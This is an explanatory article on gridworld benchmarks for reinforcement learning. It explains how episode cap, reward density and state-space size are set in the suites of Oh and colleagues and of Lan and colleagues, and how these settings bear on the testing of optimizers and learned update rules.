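# Gridworld benchmarks for reinforcement learning: what horizon, reward density and state-action space size each test

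## What is a gridworld benchmark, and what can be varied in it?

A gridworld is a simulated environment in which an agent moves from cell to cell on a grid and gets reward for reaching certain cells or collecting objects on them. Researchers use gridworlds as test problems for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from reward. A gridworld benchmark scores learning methods on one or more of these worlds. A suite is a benchmark whose designers chose several worlds that differ in stated ways, such as episode length.

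Researchers have used such suites to study optimizers, the rules that turn a learning signal into changes to a neural network's parameters. In *Learning to Optimize for Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Mahmood and colleagues (2023) tested several optimizers on simulated robots and gridworlds. One of them, STAR, did about as well as the standard optimizers on a simulated four-legged robot but failed to learn properly in a gridworld of 13 by 9 cells. If results like this hold up, a small gridworld can reveal a fault that a much more complex test misses.

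### A grid of twelve cells

One example of a gridworld is a grid three cells high and four wide. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and a coin lies in the top-right corner. At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it was. Entering the coin's cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. Every other move gives a reward of 0.

The agent's current cell is the *state*, the move it makes is the *action*, and one attempt from start to finish is an *episode*. Benchmarks usually end an episode after a maximum number of steps, the *episode cap*. The agent's *policy*, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s; an untrained agent might give all four moves a probability of 0.25. This setup is a Markov decision process, which means that the current state and action contain everything needed to predict the next state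 and reward (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). That holds on this grid because the agent's route to a cell doesn't affect what happens next.

The agent tries to maximise its *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. The shortest route to the coin takes five moves, so with γ = 0.9 the return from the start is 0.9⁴, about 0.66. An agent that takes ten extra moves gets 0.9¹⁴, about 0.23.

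The *value* of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from there if it keeps to its policy. Under the best policy a cell next to the coin has value 1, a cell two moves away 0.9, then 0.81 and 0.73, down to 0.66 at the start. A learning agent does not have these numbers and must estimate them. It could wait for the end of each episode and note the return. The alternative is *bootstrapping*, which corrects an estimate by means of a later estimate:

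$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,[\,r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,]$$

The learning rate α sets how far each correction goes. Suppose every estimate begins at 0, α is 0.5, and the agent repeatedly walks the same shortest route. The first episode changes only the estimate for the last cell before the coin, raising it to 0.5. In the second episode, the estimate for the cell before that one moves halfway towards 0.9 × 0.5 and reaches 0.225. The estimate for the start cell stays at 0 until the fifth episode. Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe this slowness as the drawback of one-step methods. They instead use the n-step return, which adds up n actual rewards before using an estimate, so a single reward directly updates the n states before it.

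The agent in this example is *tabular*, meaning it stores a separate number for every state. Most agents in current research instead use a neural network, so correcting the estimate for one cell also changes the estimates for other cells.

### Three properties to vary, and why the worlds are so small

Designers of gridworld suites mainly vary horizon, reward density and size. The *horizon* usually means the episode cap, which is the number of steps the agent has to earn reward. *Reward density* is how often reward is available, and designers often control it through the probability that a collected object reappears at each step. *Size* is the number of states and actions, which grows with the number of cells and much faster with the number of objects. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) introduced the family of environments on which Lan and colleagues modelled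 their six environments.

The researcher sets all of these values. *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* (2024) draws them at random for each new world, with maximum episode lengths from 20 to 750 steps, reappearance probabilities from 0.001 to 0.1 and grid sizes from 4 to 11.

Small gridworlds take very little compute to run. The gridworld experiment in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) repeats its entire comparison 100,000 times, each time generating fresh data and training a policy for every algorithm at every setting. Researchers can also often compute the best possible behaviour. For a small grid with known rules, a method such as policy iteration finds the exact optimum by alternately computing a policy's values and using them to improve the policy. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023)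 uses the optimum to scale scores so that an optimal policy gets 1 and anything above 0.9 counts as near optimal. Finding the optimum this way becomes harder as worlds grow. Oh and colleagues point out that when objects are placed at random in every episode, the number of states becomes exponentially large and a table of values no longer suffices.

The third reason is that a researcher can change one property and leave the others alone. This takes some care when a single parameter sets several properties. *Doubly Optimal Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets the width, height and time horizon of its grid to the same number n, and counts states as n³. Going from n = 10 to n = 30 raises the count from 1,000 to 27,000 and triples the horizon. That suits the study's aim of testing whether a method scales, but a drop in performance between the two worlds would not show which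 change caused it.

The usual alternative to a gridworld is *continuous control*, in which the agent moves a simulated robot by choosing real-valued actions, such as the torque on each joint, in a physics simulator like MuJoCo or Brax. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) trained networks to make simulated two-legged and four-legged robots walk, with up to 33 numbers describing the state and 10 actuators.

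### What an agent computes from twenty steps

The learning algorithms A2C and PPO recur in this literature. Both are *actor-critic* methods, which use one neural network for the policy (the actor) and another to estimate the value function (the critic), though the two often share layers. Of the methods that learn without a model of the environment, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) ranks actor-critic methods among the most suitable for control problems.

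A2C, short for advantage actor-critic, is the synchronous version of an algorithm that Mnih and colleagues introduced. Many copies of the environment run in parallel. In each copy the agent acts for a short stretch, 20 steps in the gridworld experiments of Lan and colleagues, and then pauses to learn. For every step in the stretch the algorithm estimates the *advantage*, that is, how much better things went than the critic had predicted:

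$$\hat A_t = \Big[\,\gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) + \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \gamma^j r_{t+j}\Big] - V(s_t)$$

The sum covers the discounted rewards the agent received, and k is the number of steps remaining, from 20 at the first step of the stretch to 1 at the last. Unless the episode ends first, the critic's value estimate for the state after the twentieth step replaces all later rewards. In a 500-step episode, most of the reward that follows an action can therefore affect that action's update only through this estimate.

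Lan and colleagues use a refinement of this formula that Schulman and colleagues worked out in their 2015 paper. It starts from the one-step error δ, the bracket in the bootstrapping rule above, and sums the errors with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the next step, so it varies little but is affected by all of the critic's mistakes. With λ = 1, the sum becomes the previous formula, which depends less on the critic but varies more. Lan and colleagues set γ to 0.995 and λ to 0.95, so the error at the last of the 20 steps has about a third of the weight of the error at the first.

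From these advantages the algorithm builds a loss, a single number to make smaller. Averaged over the stretch and over the parallel copies, it reads

$$L = -\log \pi(a_t|s_t)\,\hat A_t \;+\; 0.5\,\big(V(s_t) - \hat R_t\big)^2 \;-\; 0.01\,H(\pi)$$

with the weights that Lan and colleagues chose. The first term makes an action more likely if its advantage was positive and less likely if it was negative. The second pulls the critic towards the estimated return R̂, which is the advantage plus the critic's old prediction. The last rewards a high entropy H, meaning a policy that still spreads its choices, and so discourages the agent from settling on one habit too early. The *gradient* of L has one entry for each parameter of the networks, and that entry gives the direction and rate at which L changes when the parameter changes. Lan and colleagues use the term *agent-gradients* for all these entries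 together, the actor's and the critic's alike.

Before the agent first finds the coin in the twelve-cell grid, all rewards are 0. If the critic also predicts roughly 0 everywhere, all advantages are close to 0, so the optimizer has almost no signal to work with.

PPO, proximal policy optimization, makes several passes over the same stretch of experience instead of one. The risk is that the policy drifts far from the one that collected the data. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, therefore track the ratio ρ between an action's new and old probability and replace the first term of the loss with

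$$-\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

With ε = 0.2, once a good action's probability has risen from 0.25 to 0.30, clipping keeps any further rise from increasing the objective. On seven simulated-robot tasks, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the unclipped version −0.39, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1.

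Lan and colleagues ran A2C in their gridworlds and PPO on their robots, so their gridworld and robot results differ in learning algorithm as well as environment.

### What the optimizer does with the gradient

Write g for the gradient entry of a single parameter θ. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the simplest optimizer, and takes a step in proportion to g:

$$\Delta\theta = -\alpha g$$

If all gradients become a hundred times larger, so do all the steps, and a learning rate α that worked before may now wreck the network. RMSProp guards against this. It keeps a running average h of the squared gradient and divides by its root:

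$$h \leftarrow \beta h + (1-\beta)\,g^2, \qquad \Delta\theta = -\frac{\alpha\, g}{\sqrt{h+\epsilon}}$$

The tiny constant ε only prevents division by zero. Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed, adds a running average m of the gradient itself and corrects both averages for having started at zero (t counts the updates so far):

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2$$

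$$\hat m = \frac{m}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v = \frac{v}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \Delta\theta = -\frac{\alpha\,\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

Adam's suggested defaults are α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. Its bias correction has a visible effect on the first update, when RMSProp with β = 0.99 has h = 0.01g² and takes a step of 10α, whereas Adam takes a step of α.

Adam's steps rarely exceed α because the scale of the gradient cancels out of its fraction. They shrink when successive gradients have opposite signs, since m then averages out towards zero while v does not. Kingma and Ba note one exception to the limit. If a parameter's gradient becomes nonzero after a long time at zero, the step is α(1−β₁)/√(1−β₂), or about 3.2α with the defaults. This could well happen to some parameters in a gridworld where the agent seldom finds reward.

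### Learned optimizers and meta-training

SGD, RMSProp and Adam all fit one template, which Lan and colleagues write as

$$(\Delta\theta,\ h') = U_\phi(z,\ h)$$

The function U takes an input z, such as the gradient, and a memory h, and returns a parameter change and an updated memory. Classical optimizers use a hand-designed formula for U, while a *learned optimizer* uses a small neural network with its own parameters φ. Optim4RL, built by Lan and colleagues, contains two recurrent networks (networks that carry a memory from one update to the next) with eight hidden units each. It applies the same φ to each of the agent's parameters separately, so it works with agents of any size.

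*Meta-training* searches for a good φ using two nested loops. In the version that Lan and colleagues use, the inner loop holds φ fixed while the learned optimizer updates an agent four times, each time on a new stretch of experience. The updated agent's loss is then computed on a fifth stretch. The outer loop backpropagates that loss through all four updates to get a gradient for φ, which Adam uses to update φ. Four updates are few compared with the thousands that a training run may need. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a longer inner loop might produce a more farsighted optimizer, but it takes more memory and computation.

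Another method, an evolution strategy, avoids the chain rule. It changes φ in random directions, trains with each variant and moves φ towards the variants that did better. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), a later evaluation of VeLO, reports that this learned optimizer for supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) was trained this way.

Oh and colleagues went further and meta-trained a *learned update rule*. Their network takes in the rewards, episode endings, probabilities of the chosen actions and the agent's vector of predictions, and outputs targets for the agent's policy and predictions. It replaces the hand-written advantage and critic loss, but an ordinary optimizer (SGD or Adam) still applies the resulting gradient.

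Either kind of meta-training requires training many agents from scratch, so worlds that take little compute to simulate are especially useful. Metz and Harrison (2022), in *VeLO*, report using about 4,000 TPU-months, the equivalent of 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for a month, on a wide variety of tasks. Lan and colleagues meta-trained Optim4RL on their six gridworlds in a few GPU-hours. The two optimizers were built with very different aims, so the figures do not measure efficiency, but they do show that a laboratory with modest means can meta-train an optimizer on gridworlds. The suite also serves as the optimizer's training data, so any regularity its worlds share can end up in φ.

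## How are the published suites built, and why these settings?

Both Oh and colleagues and Lan and colleagues fill their gridworlds with objects that the agent can collect, and they describe each object by three numbers:

$$[\,r,\ \epsilon_{\text{term}},\ \epsilon_{\text{respawn}}\,]$$

Here r is the reward for collecting the object, and the termination probability ε_term is the chance that collecting it ends the episode. A collected object disappears, and at each later step it reappears with probability ε_respawn, the respawn probability. The remaining settings that define a world are the grid size, the list of objects and the episode cap.

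An object with respawn probability p returns on the kth step with probability (1−p)^(k−1) p, so the average wait is 1/p steps. That is 2 steps at p = 0.5, 20 at p = 0.05 and 100 at p = 0.01. At p = 0 the object never returns.

### One episode by hand

Lan and colleagues' smallest world with the shorter episode cap has four rows, six columns and at most 50 steps per episode. It contains a good object, [1.0, 0.0, 0.5], and a bad object, [−1.0, 0.5, 0.5]. The agent has nine actions, since it can stay where it is or move to any of the eight neighbouring cells.

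Suppose the agent starts at row 1, column 1, with the good object at row 3, column 4 and the bad one at row 1, column 3. The agent reaches the good object at step 3 with two diagonal moves and one sideways move. It gets a reward of 1, and the episode continues because this object's termination probability is 0. At step 4 the agent stays put and the object does not return. At step 5 the object reappears at row 1, column 6, two diagonal moves away, and the agent collects it again at step 7. At step 8 the good object reappears at row 1, column 2.

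The agent is now four moves from its next reward. The top row and row 2 are equally short routes because a diagonal move counts the same as a straight one. An agent that hasn't yet learned about the bad object may well take the top row, where it lands on the object at step 11 and gets −1. The episode then ends with probability 0.5, in which case its total reward is 1.

The 50% chance that a collision ends the episode lowers the expected return more than the penalty of 1 does. Agents that Lan and colleagues trained in this world reach returns of about 11, or 0.22 per step. At that pace the 39 remaining steps would bring another 8.6, so the collision lowers the return by 1 + 0.5 × 8.6 on average, or about 5.3 before discounting. With a cap of 500 steps and the same pace, the loss would be about 55, roughly ten times as large, even though the bad object's three parameters are the same.

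### The fifteen environments of Oh and colleagues

Oh and colleagues built fifteen environments to meta-train a learned update rule, with five in each of three families they call tabular grid worlds, random grid worlds and delayed chains.

In a tabular gridworld the objects stay in the same places for an agent's whole *lifetime*, meaning its training from the first step to the last. A new agent gets a new arrangement. In a random gridworld the objects start every episode in new places, and they reappear in new places after the agent collects them. The ten gridworlds have these settings:

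| Family | World | Grid | Objects | Episode cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | Dense | 11 × 11 | 2 × [1, 0, 0.05], [−1, 0.5, 0.1], [−1, 0, 0.5] | 500 |
| Tabular | Sparse | 13 × 13 | [1, 1, 0], [−1, 1, 0] | 50 |
| Tabular | Long Horizon | 11 × 11 | 2 × [1, 0, 0.01], 2 × [−1, 0.5, 1] | 1,000 |
| Tabular | Longer Horizon | 7 × 9 | 2 × [1, 0.1, 0.01], 5 × [−1, 0.8, 1] | 2,000 |
| Tabular | Long Dense | 11 × 11 | 4 × [1, 0, 0.005] | 2,000 |
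| Random | Dense | 11 × 11 | as tabular Dense | 500 |
| Random | Long Horizon | 11 × 11 | as tabular Long Horizon | 1,000 |
| Random | Small | 5 × 7 | 2 × [1, 0, 0.05], 2 × [−1, 0.5, 0.1] | 500 |
| Random | Small Sparse | 5 × 7 | [1, 1, 1], 2 × [−1, 1, 1] | 50 |
| Random | Very Dense | 11 × 11 | [1, 0, 1] | 2,000 |

Each lifetime also draws one of two action sets. The first has nine movement actions, and the agent automatically collects an object when it reaches the object's cell. The second adds nine actions for collecting an object from the agent's own cell or an adjacent one, so the agent can walk over a bad object without harm.

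Some of the names are misleading. In Long Dense, an object takes 200 steps on average to return, so even a perfect collector gets only about 40 rewards in 2,000 steps. Very Dense has a single object, but it reappears at the next step, on average about five moves away, so a good agent can collect it well over 300 times in 2,000 steps.

Episodes in Longer Horizon are also much shorter than its cap of 2,000 steps suggests until the agent learns to avoid bad objects. These objects occupy five of the 63 cells and reappear immediately, and each collision ends the episode with probability 0.8. An untrained agent with only the nine movement actions would hit one on roughly 8% of its steps if it spread its time evenly over the grid, so its episodes would last about 16 steps.

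The delayed chains have no grid. The agent chooses between two actions at every step, but only the first choice counts, and it earns 1 or −1 at the end of the episode. The correct action is redrawn at random each episode and is visible in the state. The chains are modelled on Umbrella, an environment in the *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* by Osband, Doron and colleagues (2020). Oh and colleagues draw the chain length once per lifetime, from 5 to 30 steps in the short versions and from 5 to 50 in the long ones.

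Both lengths also come in a noisy version, in which the states in the middle of the chain give a random reward of 1 or −1 whatever the agent does. In a chain of 30 steps, the total of about 28 such rewards has a standard deviation of about 5.3, while the right first action improves the return by only 2. An agent that compared average returns would have to try each action about 56 times before the difference reached twice its standard error. In the fifth chain, the agent observes 22 bits and has to learn that only 2 matter, because the other 20 are random at every step.

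Oh and colleagues designed these environments to capture basic challenges of reinforcement learning, naming delayed reward, noisy reward and long-term credit assignment (working out which earlier action earned a reward). They do not say which worlds test which challenges, but the chains clearly cover all three and add little else.

Much of the difficulty in the gridworlds comes from the caps on episode length. The agents update every 20 steps, but most training episodes last between 20 and 2,000 steps, so Oh and colleagues conclude that the update rule has to discover predictions with a long-term meaning. A 50-step chain also requires this, because the deciding action and its reward never fall within the same 20 steps.

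Compute requirements probably explain part of the mix as well. Nine of the fifteen environments (all the tabular gridworlds and four of the chains) use tabular agents. A lifetime in a tabular gridworld lasts 3 million steps, and one in a random gridworld, where the agent needs a neural network, lasts 30 million. Each update uses 20 steps from each of 64 parallel copies of the environment, 1,280 steps in all, so the two kinds of lifetime contain about 2,300 and 23,000 updates. Oh and colleagues do not justify the individual settings, such as why they chose a respawn probability of 0.05 rather than, say, 0.1.

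### The six gridworlds of Lan and colleagues

Lan and colleagues kept only the random gridworlds, with the nine movement actions. They replaced the unsystematic variation of the earlier set with two levels of each property, and named each gridworld after its levels.

| World | Grid (rows × columns) | Good objects | Bad objects | Episode cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| big_sparse_short | 10 × 12 | 2 × [1, 0, 0.05] | 2 × [−1, 0.5, 0.05] | 50 |
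| big_sparse_long | 12 × 10 | 2 × [1, 0, 0.05] | 2 × [−1, 0.5, 0.05] | 500 |
| big_dense_short | 9 × 13 | 2 × [1, 0, 0.5] | 2 × [−1, 0.5, 0.5] | 50 |
| big_dense_long | 13 × 9 | 2 × [1, 0, 0.5] | 2 × [−1, 0.5, 0.5] | 500 |
| small_dense_short | 4 × 6 | [1, 0, 0.5] | [−1, 0.5, 0.5] | 50 |
| small_dense_long | 6 × 4 | [1, 0, 0.5] | [−1, 0.5, 0.5] | 500 |

The long and short versions of a world have the same objects and the same number of cells, with rows and columns swapped, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of the cap. In this respect, the design is cleaner than that of Oh and colleagues. Nothing published explains why the rows and columns are swapped.

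The other two properties, reward density and state-action space size, are isolated less cleanly. In the dense worlds, bad objects return faster as well as good ones, so these worlds are more dangerous than the sparse ones as well as richer in rewards. They are also slightly smaller than the big sparse worlds, with 117 cells against 120, though that hardly matters. The small worlds have a fifth of the cells and half the objects, so rewards lie closer together and the agent has less to keep track of. Lan and colleagues describe their gridworlds as differing in "state-action spaces", but all six have nine actions and differ only in the number of states.

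"Sparse" and "dense" are also relative terms here. The sparse worlds of Lan and colleagues have the same good objects, two of [1, 0, 0.05], as the world that Oh and colleagues call Dense. The sparse world of Oh and colleagues offers at most one reward, because the episode ends at the first object. Comparing results across the two suites therefore requires checking the object settings rather than relying on the labels.

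The suite varies three properties at two levels each, which gives eight combinations, but it includes only six. It leaves out the two small, sparse gridworlds, one with a short cap and one with a long cap. Going by the pattern of the table, both would be grids of 24 cells with objects [1, 0, 0.05] and [−1, 0.5, 0.05]. Lan and colleagues give no reason for the omission.

Their absence limits which effects the suite can separate. It has three pairs of worlds that differ in cap, two that differ in density and two that differ in size. Both density pairs use big grids, and both size pairs use dense reward. So if an optimizer fails in the big sparse worlds, the suite cannot show whether sparse reward alone is enough to make it fail or whether the large space is also needed. The closest match to a missing combination is Small Sparse, from the earlier suite, which has 35 cells and a cap of 50. But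 its reward is sparse because the first object ends the episode, not because objects are slow to return.

The purpose of the six worlds helps explain the gap. Lan and colleagues wanted to meta-train a general-purpose optimizer, which has to handle gradients of very different sizes. They therefore designed the worlds to produce a wide range of agent-gradients, and multiplied the rewards in each world by a constant between 1 and 1,000. A missing combination matters little in such training data, but it does matter when later readers treat the suite as a diagnostic test.

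### How many states the worlds have

The size of a gridworld depends much more on whether its objects move than on the area of the grid. In a tabular gridworld the state consists of the agent's cell and, for each object, whether it is present or gone. With p cells and m objects there are p × 2^m states, the formula that Oh and colleagues give. Their Dense world has 121 cells and four objects:

$$121 \times 2^4 = 1{,}936$$

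A tabular agent needs a row of action probabilities for each of these states, so its policy table has 17,424 entries with nine actions and 34,848 with eighteen. Longer Horizon has about half as many cells but seven objects, so it has 63 × 2^7 = 8,064 states, the most of the five tabular gridworlds.

The formula gives an upper limit on the number of states. For the tabular Sparse world, that limit is 169 × 2^2 = 676, but collecting either object ends the episode, so the agent acts only while both are present, in at most 169 states.

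Once the objects move, each of them can be in any cell or absent. That multiplies the count by p + 1 for every object instead of by 2. A small world of Lan and colleagues has 24 cells and two objects, so it has at most

$$24 \times 25^2 = 15{,}000$$

states. If objects never share a cell with each other or with the agent, the figure falls to 13,272. For the dense big worlds, with 117 cells and four objects, the limit is

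$$117 \times 118^4 \approx 2.3 \times 10^{10}$$

or about 23 billion. In 500 million steps, an enormous training run for a gridworld, an agent could visit at most about 2% of them. If the objects stayed in place, the same grids would have 96 and 1,872 states. Moving the objects therefore raises the small world's count about 150-fold, and the big world's about 12 million-fold.

The number of states depends on the number of objects as well as the area. Very Dense covers 121 cells but has a single object, so it has at most 121 × 122 = 14,762 states, slightly fewer than the 24-cell world of Lan and colleagues. The Small world of Oh and colleagues has only 35 cells, but its four objects bring it to 35 × 36^4, or about 59 million states. That is about 4,000 times as many as in the 24-cell world, which is also called small.

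Many of these states are equivalent, and a neural network can exploit that. Two good objects with identical numbers are interchangeable, and so are two bad ones, which cuts the number of states in the big worlds by nearly a factor of four, to about 6 billion. Oh and colleagues give the agent a stack of grids of zeros and ones with one layer for each *type* of object, so swapping two good objects changes nothing. Lan and colleagues describe a stack with one layer for each object, so the same swap changes the input. Their stack has 4 × 117 = 468 binary numbers for a big world of 117 cells and 2 × 24 = 48 for a small one, so they use a different network for each size.

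Neither description includes a layer for the agent, although the agent needs to know where it is relative to an object to walk to it. An implementation could add a layer or shift the whole picture so that the agent is always in the same place. The choice affects the difficulty. If the picture shifted and wrapped around at the edges, the agent would see only where the objects lie relative to itself. A small world would then have at most 25^2 = 625 different pictures instead of 15,000, but the agent could no longer tell where the walls are. Researchers rebuilding the suite would need to take this detail from the released code, since the published text doesn't specify it.

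### Hand-picked worlds and sampled worlds

Fifteen or six worlds are few when the aim is to train a general learning rule. Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, turned the tabular gridworlds of Oh and colleagues into a space to sample from. A point in that space fixes the episode cap, the size of the grid, the walls, the agent's starting cell and the number of objects. Each object then has its own position, reward, termination probability and respawn probability. *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* uses one of the distributions from their code and prints its ranges, which stand here beside the hand-picked settings:

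| Setting | Oh and colleagues, ten gridworlds | Lan and colleagues, six gridworlds | Sampled distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode cap | 50 to 2,000 | 50 or 500 | 20 to 750 |
| Grid side | 5 to 13 | 4 to 13 | 4 to 11 |
| Number of objects | 1 to 7 | 2 or 4 | 1 to 6 |
| Reward per object | −1 or 1 | −1 or 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Termination probability | 0 to 1 | 0 or 0.5 | 0.01 to 1 |
| Respawn probability | 0 to 1 | 0.05 or 0.5 | 0.001 to 0.1 |
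| Walls inside the grid | none | none | 15 |

Almost none of the sixteen hand-picked gridworlds fits within the sampled ranges. All six worlds of Lan and colleagues fall outside because their good objects never end the episode, whereas every sampled object has at least a 1% chance of ending it. Objects in their dense worlds also respawn five times as fast as the sampled maximum. Small Sparse would fit if it had walls, since its respawn probability has no effect.

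The range of termination probabilities shapes what a typical sampled world is like. If sampling is uniform and independent for each object, half the objects carry a penalty, and only one in eleven has a termination probability below 0.1, low enough that an agent can expect to collect it at least ten times before the episode ends. Averaged over worlds with one to six objects, only about 15% contain a rewarding object that the agent can collect this often. In most of the others, the agent can collect a few objects at best. A distribution with caps up to 750 thus produces few worlds that reward long, steady collection, whereas all six worlds of Lan and colleagues do.

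Jackson and colleagues point out a related weakness of uniform sampling. It rarely produces the maze-like walls that make the shortest path to an object unusually long and exploration hard.

They also compared hand-picked worlds with random ones. They meta-trained the learned update rule of Oh and colleagues on different sets of gridworlds and tested it on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Some training sets contained randomly sampled worlds, up to 1,024 of them. Another used the five tabular gridworlds of Oh and colleagues, with Longer Horizon enlarged from 7 × 9 to 9 × 9 to match the square grids of the random worlds. Results improved with the number of random worlds, and the correlation was significant. But training on the five hand-picked worlds gave better results than training on 64 random ones.

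Jackson and colleagues attribute this to how informative the worlds are, since Oh and colleagues had chosen them to stress randomness and credit assignment. That is plausible, but a simpler explanation might be that the hand-picked worlds covered a wider range of settings. If the random worlds in this experiment came from ranges like those in the table, no number of random draws would have produced the hand-picked set's caps of 1,000 and 2,000 or its freely collectable rewards. A single hand-picked set and five training runs per condition are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

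As a remedy, Jackson and colleagues propose keeping the sampling and adding a filter. For each sampled world they train one agent with the learned rule and another with A2C. They score the world by its *algorithmic regret*, which is A2C's final return minus the learned rule's. A high score marks a world that an ordinary algorithm can master but the learned rule cannot yet, which excludes trivial or impossible worlds. To test the score, they collected 10,000 new worlds, ranked them and trained new rules on the highest-scoring ones. On MinAtar, these rules outperformed rules trained on the same number of random worlds at every set size. They also outperformed rules trained on equal numbers of hand-picked worlds.

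The gap between high-scoring and random worlds narrowed as the sets grew. Jackson and colleagues expected this, because larger sets include lower-ranked worlds. Their full method continues selecting worlds during meta-training. It stores up to 4,000 high-regret worlds and draws from them about half the time.

This kind of selection makes benchmark scores harder to interpret. The worlds are chosen by which rule failed in them, so their settings have no simple meaning, and a poor score can't be attributed to a long horizon or a sparse reward in particular. The filter produces good training material, but a designer who wants to explain a failure still needs worlds that differ in known, deliberate ways.

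Some evaluations combine sampled and hand-picked worlds. *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* meta-trains its optimizer on the sampled distribution, then tests it on Dense, Sparse and Long Horizon from Oh and colleagues, each in its original settings, and on three mazes from the Minigrid library. The mazes are 13 by 13 cells, with caps between 25 and 50 steps. Their walls are fixed, but the rewards and probabilities of their three objects vary from run to run. The walls and grid sizes are outside the training distribution, so the mazes test whether the optimizer can handle layouts that random placement would hardly ever produce.

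### Raising one difficulty at a time

All the suites described so far either vary several properties at once between worlds or give each property only two levels. Other benchmarks take one simple environment and make it harder in small steps.

The Behaviour Suite, usually called bsuite, varies one source of difficulty at a time. Its Umbrella experiments use the same kind of chain as Oh and colleagues. One experiment lengthens the chain step by step and changes nothing else, and another keeps the length fixed and adds more and more irrelevant bits to the observation. Each produces a curve showing how performance declines as difficulty grows. Oh and colleagues instead draw the length of their delayed chains at random for each lifetime, which suits meta-training because the rule is trained on every length. But an average over those lengths would hide the point at which learning breaks down.

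*MDP Playground* (2019), by Rajan and colleagues, applies the same principle to small artificial decision processes. The researcher can change the reward delay, the reward density or the amount of noise while holding the others constant.

The six worlds of Lan and colleagues fall between these approaches. Like a sampled distribution, they combine difficulties, so they can reveal an optimizer that copes with a long cap or a big grid but not both. But the only caps are 50 and 500, so a failure at 500 could mean that performance declined gradually or that it collapsed somewhere in between. Running the same world at caps of, say, 100, 200 and 300 would help distinguish the two, and requires changing only one number in the recipe.

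## What does a longer horizon test?

Researchers use "horizon" for three quantities. The *episode cap*, the usual meaning in gridworld suites, is the maximum number of steps in an episode. The *discount horizon*, 1/(1−γ), is part of the learning algorithm and is roughly the number of steps over which future reward keeps substantial weight. The *reward delay* is the number of steps between an action and the reward it causes. A suite can change the cap and leave the other two unchanged, which is partly why running one world at several caps would show where performance drops but not what makes the world hard for the agent.

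### What changes when only the cap changes

Lan and colleagues use γ = 0.995 by default in all six gridworlds, so the discount horizon is 200 steps whether episodes are capped at 50 steps or 500. A reward 50 steps away keeps 0.995⁵⁰, or 78%, of its weight, and a reward 500 steps away keeps 8%, so at the start of a long episode the agent gives little weight to rewards near the end.

The reward delay hardly changes either. In a 9 by 13 grid, two cells are at most 12 moves apart, and about 5 on average. In the small grids, the maximum is 5 moves and the average about 2.3. A longer cap gives the agent time for more of these short trips without making any of them longer.

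Collisions that end the episode are an exception, because the reward lost to them grows with the cap. A longer cap therefore tests whether the agent learns to avoid losing many future rewards, even though each is only a few moves from the last.

A longer cap also makes learning depend more on bootstrapping. If the agent learns from 20-step stretches and reward arrives at a steady rate, about 57% of the reward in a 50-step episode, discounted from the first step, lies beyond the first stretch, where the agent has only the critic's estimate. In a 500-step episode, the share is about 90%.

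Finally, a longer horizon makes returns larger. Trained agents in small_dense_short earn a steady 0.22 reward per step. At that rate, the discounted return from the start is about 10 with a 50-step cap and 40 with a 500-step cap. The critic's loss is a squared error, so a critic that begins by predicting 0 gets an error signal four times as large in the longer world. An optimizer that handles large gradients badly could therefore do worse there for reasons that have little to do with planning.

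When the step cap rises tenfold, Optim4RL's return only roughly triples, from about 11 in small_dense_short to 32 in small_dense_long. At the short task's rate of 0.22 per step, a return of 32 takes about 146 steps, which suggests that collisions end many of the long episodes well before step 500. The agents may also collect objects more slowly in the long task.

Lan and colleagues also scale rewards differently in the long and short worlds during meta-training. They multiply rewards by 1,000 in small_dense_long and by 100 in small_dense_short. In the big worlds, the short version gets the larger multiplier (10 against 1 with dense reward, and 100 against 10 with sparse reward). With these multipliers, a difference in results between a long world and its short counterpart mixes the effect of the cap with that of a tenfold change in reward.

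### A chain in which the first action decides everything

In the delayed chains of Oh and colleagues, the first of up to 50 actions determines the final reward, so a longer chain means a longer delay. Exploration is trivial because a random first action is right half the time. Without noise, a chain gives only one reward, whatever its length. Lengthening the chain therefore mainly changes how far the learning signal has to travel.

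An ordinary actor-critic agent that learns from 20-step stretches needs several episodes to learn a 50-step chain. If a new stretch begins with each episode, the final reward in the first episode corrects only the estimates for steps 41 to 50. The estimates for steps 21 to 40 improve in a later episode, once the critic predicts something useful for step 41. The signal reaches the first action in a third episode at the earliest, and in practice it takes longer because each correction is partial. Until then, the agent has no reason to prefer one first action over the other.

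Discounting also weakens the signal. Oh and colleagues use discount factors of 0.99 and 0.995, which reduce a reward 49 steps away to 61% and 78% of its value.

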